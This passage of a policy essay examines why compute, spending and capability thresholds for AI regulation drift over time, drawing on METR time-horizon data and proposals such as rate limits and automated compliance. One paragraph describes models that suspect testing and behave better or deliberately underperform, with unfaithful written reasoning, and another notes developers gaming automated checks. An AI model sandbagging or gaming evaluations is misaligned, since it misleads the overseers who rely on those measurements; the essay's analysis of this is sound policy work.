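The second condition is already in doubt. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of writing a working attack on a piece of software, and its user can test each attempt automatically. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. The 100 attempts use 100 times as much computing as a single attempt, but the training compute hasn't changed. Developers also let models reason at length before answering, which has a similar effect. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might in this way match one trained with 10²⁶ that answers straight away. The comparison is hypothetical, but even a much smaller gain would matter for a model just below a threshold.

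Developers can also reuse what someone else has trained. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model a little further on a particular task, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model right at the EU threshold, that would be under 10²³ operations. In some cases, the new developer has duties only if the original training counts towards the new model's total. The EU counts "cumulative compute", but Caputo thinks regulators would have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to cover the compute that reasoning adds. He also notes that the AI Act's duties apply to a "model", although a model combined with tools and memory may be a more important source of risk.

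Some harms need little compute. In Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier's *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (2026), a podcast discussion, Frazier gives the example of AI companions that push young users towards certain behaviours. A training-compute threshold high enough to spare small developers would miss most of those products.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That is too harsh if a threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. Ansari, who shares most of her criticisms, still considers training compute useful for choosing which models to evaluate further. Flagging a harmless large model matters less in that case, because its developer loses only the cost of the evaluation. The dangerous models that regulators miss are a greater problem, and adjusting the threshold will not catch all of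 them.

### Two years later

A spending threshold would cover requests, agents and long reasoning in one figure, but it would allow more AI use as prices fell. For example, a law might require AI providers to verify the identity of any customer who spends over $10,000 a month. If the price of a given result falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for test scores, then after two years $10,000 would buy 169 times as much. Customers could stay anonymous while buying what would have cost $1.69 million a month when the law passed.

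No single training threshold can both catch dangerous models and spare smaller firms for long. O'Keefe points out that operations are getting cheaper and that developers get more ability out of each one. Cheaper operations bring smaller firms over the threshold, while better methods let dangerous models stay under it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Legislators who want to catch that ability should lower the threshold tenfold. But O'Keefe explains that people also chose compute thresholds to spare firms that can't easily afford compliance, and legislators with that aim should raise the threshold as operations get cheaper.

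Capability changes fastest. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tests, where answers can be checked automatically.

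One proposal is that OpenAI should halt when a model's time horizon passes two months, or about 350 hours of full-time work. A horizon of 27 hours is 3.7 doublings short of that limit, or a little over 13 months away. If a legislature took two years to pass such a limit, models would probably cross it long before the law took effect.

### Tests that run out of room

The full title of the METR post adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that to find out how difficult a two-month task is, METR would have to pay a skilled person to spend two months on it. At $60 an hour, having three people attempt each of 50 such tasks would cost about $3 million. The time horizon would grow by nearly half in those two months at the current pace.

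METR has often had to estimate how long its longer tasks take people, and the estimates matter. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) describes the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which could do almost all of the tasks. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, time horizons take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought it much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her original forecast, but it had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the two figures may not be comparable.

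ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift the date when models cross the two-month limit by about four months either way, so they might cross it nine months from now or nearly eighteen. This gives some support to thresholds based on the pace of progress, which testers seem to measure more reliably than its level. But a threshold based on pace alone could restrict fast progress at a harmless level or miss slow progress at a dangerous one.

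Equal multiples of an AI time horizon don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A law that tightened safeguards with every tenfold gain would have tightened them too early at 30 minutes.

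These tests also leave out much of what researchers do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for AI performance on real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's conversion of scores on one index into METR's units. But regulators setting a threshold for AI that can take over research would need to decide which of these figures to use. At the pace METR reports, time horizons take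 about 18 months to grow 33-fold.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested. A model that behaves better in response, or deliberately does worse, will seem further from a threshold than it is. Testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. Ansari says companies can already do this, but he warns that the reasoning may not faithfully show how the model reached its answer. He rates the method adequate in only two of twelve situations.

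Outsiders face a further difficulty because the company holds the best evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is a sensible safeguard, but readers still have to take METR's word for how the evidence supports its conclusions. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

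### Repairs and what they cost

Legislators can deal with drift by making a threshold expire, say after two years, unless they renew it. This forces a review, but if they are busy or deadlocked, even a good threshold lapses. They could instead index it, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it keeps up with the industry automatically. But if the largest run grew fivefold, the threshold would too, and some models that had required safeguards one year would be exempt the next, despite being just as dangerous. An index based on algorithmic efficiency would avoid this by lowering the threshold over time, but somebody would have to measure efficiency, and small developers would gradually come under the law.

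A rebuttable presumption, like the EU's, is a better way to correct for a poor proxy. In Kaplow's terms, the threshold is a rule that costs little to apply to most models, and regulators bear the higher cost of applying a standard only in disputed cases. The developer bears most of the cost of rebuttal, which is reasonable for a company that could afford the training run. Finding dangerous models below the threshold is harder, because their developers have no reason to volunteer them for review.

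There is a case for light reporting duties below the main threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The report favours letting developers design their own safety practices while requiring them to disclose evidence that the government can check. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as an unsettled question for California, though New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. A one-page report from every developer above a tenth of the threshold would at least let regulators see whether worrying abilities were appearing below it. The reports would need to stay short to limit legal costs. Frazier estimates that a start-up pays about $5,000 in outside legal fees just to update a privacy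 policy, which is 9 percent of a typical start-up's monthly spending.

Rate limits cap how much a customer can do in a given time, deliberately restoring some of the slowness that AI removed. They don't require anyone to prove bad intent, and even a crude limit gives people time to notice a problem. Ansari rates them adequate in two of the six situations where they apply and partly adequate in the other four. He rates identity checks lower. Rate limits also hinder honest heavy users, such as a hospital that wants to check all its software in a weekend. Providers can reduce this problem by raising the limit for customers who identify themselves and explain what they are doing, which makes the arrangement more like a warrant.

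It often helps to have the recipients enforce the limit. If volunteers who maintain a program can repair 20 flaws a week, they could accept 20 reports a week, no matter how many accounts or AI companies the reports came from. They would see every report themselves, as arXiv sees every paper submitted to it, so nobody would have to link accounts. Bad reports could still crowd out good ones, so the volunteers would need to rank them, perhaps by the sender's past accuracy. This doesn't work for surveillance or cyberattacks, because the targets may not notice them.

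AI could also make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a legal duty would start only once AI tools could do the compliance work at an acceptable price. Start-ups could then follow rules that only large companies can afford today, so legislators would have less need for a compute threshold that exempts start-ups. Pearl (2026) is similarly hopeful in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* that AI-driven compliance makes inefficient cybersecurity rules less of a problem.

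In the podcast, Rozenshtein objects that companies might train their models to pass the automated check without making them any safer. Frazier replies that companies would have little incentive to do this because they get no reward for a good result. That may be true of a routine disclosure, but a developer that scores just below a threshold is rewarded by avoiding expensive safeguards. Automated compliance can also be too strict. McKenna and Hartzog describe how online platforms received so many copyright complaints that they had a strong incentive to build systems such as Content ID, which handle complaints far more cheaply but also block some lawful uses.

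O'Keefe accepts that AI can't do everything a regulator might require. It can't replace people when a law requires human testers to try to make a model misbehave, and it can't shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release. For other tasks, falling prices would for once help the regulator. An automated check that costs $100,000 today would cost about $600 in two years if its price fell as fast as the price of reaching a given test score in Epoch's data. The regulator would still have to pay an official to read the results and decide whether to believe them.
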